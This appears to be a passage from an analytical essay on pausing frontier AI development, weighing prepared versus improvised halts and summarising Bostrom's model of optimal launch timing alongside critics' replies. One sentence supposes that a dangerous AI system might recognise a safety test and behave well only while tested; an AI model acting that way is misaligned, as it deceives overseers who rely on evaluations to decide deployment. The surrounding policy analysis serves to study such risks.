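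Preparation is worthwhile on safety grounds if this reduction is larger than any risk of catastrophe that preparation adds. For example, preparation might encourage companies to race towards a threshold, or lead to a pause that ends in a sudden jump in capability. If such effects add more than 1.6 percentage points to the risk in the 10% case, waiting is safer.

One way preparation could add risk is by leading to a needless early halt. Suppose the chance of an early halt is 20% whether or not the danger is real. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, the chance of a needless halt is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. To cancel the benefit of 1.6 percentage points, each needless halt would have to raise the risk of catastrophe by about 9 points, which seems a lot for a short pause. But if prepared halts work no better than improvised ones, the benefit is only 0.24 points, and each needless halt would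 have to raise the risk by only 1.3 points to cancel it.

None of these inputs has a measured value, though the evidence for some is better than for others.

| Input | Relevant evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, a survivable crisis first | The Hugging Face attack was survivable, and OpenAI admitted its part | A guess, because weaker systems may behave differently from later ones |
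| *w*₀, an improvised halt works | The attack led to no binding federal limit within four months, and companies' own halts to training lasted days or weeks | Some evidence that it is low |
| *w*₁, a prepared halt works | American circuit breakers worked in 2020, but China's failed in 2016, as did OpenAI's automatic stop in September 2026 | A guess, with mixed evidence from other fields |
| *e*, an early halt | Anthropic delayed one training run, but no government has halted frontier development before a crisis | A guess, probably low without new laws |
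| Chance that the danger is real | Experts' estimates range from a few per cent to over 90% | Disputed |
| Risk that preparation adds | Critics have described many possible harms but measured none for AI | A guess |

People can learn more about *w*₁ before a crisis than about most of the others. A company can rehearse an emergency stop and count how often it works, and governments can test whether inspectors notice a hidden training run. Rehearsals could reveal a plan that is unlikely to work, though they would not show how officials behave under real political pressure.

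### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The comparison so far counts only catastrophes, but delaying AI might also delay medical advances that save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people should wait, given both the risk of catastrophe and the lives lost to delay. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive.

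Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it gives a longer expected life than never doing so if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The figure is so high because of the assumption that superintelligence would make lives extremely long. If it extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

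In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ today's death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best waiting time is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the 2.5% chance that a person dies of something else in that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

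| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

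Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest in the period before general release, when they have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study. In his main scenarios, safety work in that period first removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, then 25% a year for the next 12 months. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year, and finally to 2%. Together, the two fast periods cut the risk by almost half. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 or 9.4 months, depending on how fast safety improves in the other periods.

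He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then being ready to pause before using it widely. When he also lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development, reaching AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive is often best. The model therefore supports a late pause but not slowing down now. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised the paper's conclusion similarly, writing that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

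The short, late pause follows largely from the assumed timetable. In Bostrom's table of eight scenarios and seven starting risks, 32 of the 44 pauses end when one of the assumed periods of safety progress ends. Bostrom has a plausible reason to expect rapid learning at first, but no data on how long it would last. If that period lasted three years instead of just over one, many of the best pauses would probably be longer.

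He has better evidence for some other inputs. Death rates come from population statistics, and the figure for how much people dislike gambling with their remaining years comes from health economics. But he assumes the starting risk and the rates of safety progress. He also assumes the 1,400-year life, although he calculates it from real death rates among young adults.

Bostrom also models safety tests and concludes that the best plan is to launch if the system keeps passing them and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly increases the risk. This supports basing restart conditions on evidence instead of fixed dates. However, the model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to how dangerous it is,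 while a real one might recognise the test and behave well.

Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. Besides the harms other critics describe, he fears that a national security exemption would move AI work into the military, and that people would face the dangers of existing AI for longer without better systems to protect them. He says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

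### Whose interests count

The main replies to Bostrom concern what he leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

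Readers raised similar objections in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the paper's ethical framework predetermines its answer, because gambling on AI will look attractive if only living people's welfare matters and only AI can greatly extend it. Others noted that Bostrom gives no probability that ordinary medicine will lengthen lives, though he says this could justify a much longer wait. They also noted that he omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude.

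Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex ethical view and was worth studying separately. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, and it means that his waiting times are not advice on what to do overall.

Counting future generations can make the best wait much longer. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, that a successful launch ends all later risk, and that the risk of extinction from everything except AI is 0.1% a year, an invented figure. In Bostrom's formula, *m*₀ is then 0.001 and *m*₁ is zero. If the starting risk from AI is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 29 years. This assumes that safety research can keep up that pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts.

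*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reached the same conclusion in general terms. Delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity's survival if the danger from AI is large compared with other dangers to humanity's survival, and to increase it if the danger from AI is small. But taking humanity's long-term survival into account does not always justify waiting until AI is almost perfectly safe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take.

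Even people who accept Bostrom's timing have a reason to prepare. He considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts any current lead at only a few months, while the best pause in his model often lasts 1.3 years. Rivals would have to join for a pause to last that long. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. The two governments would have to prepare those inspections before the pause began.
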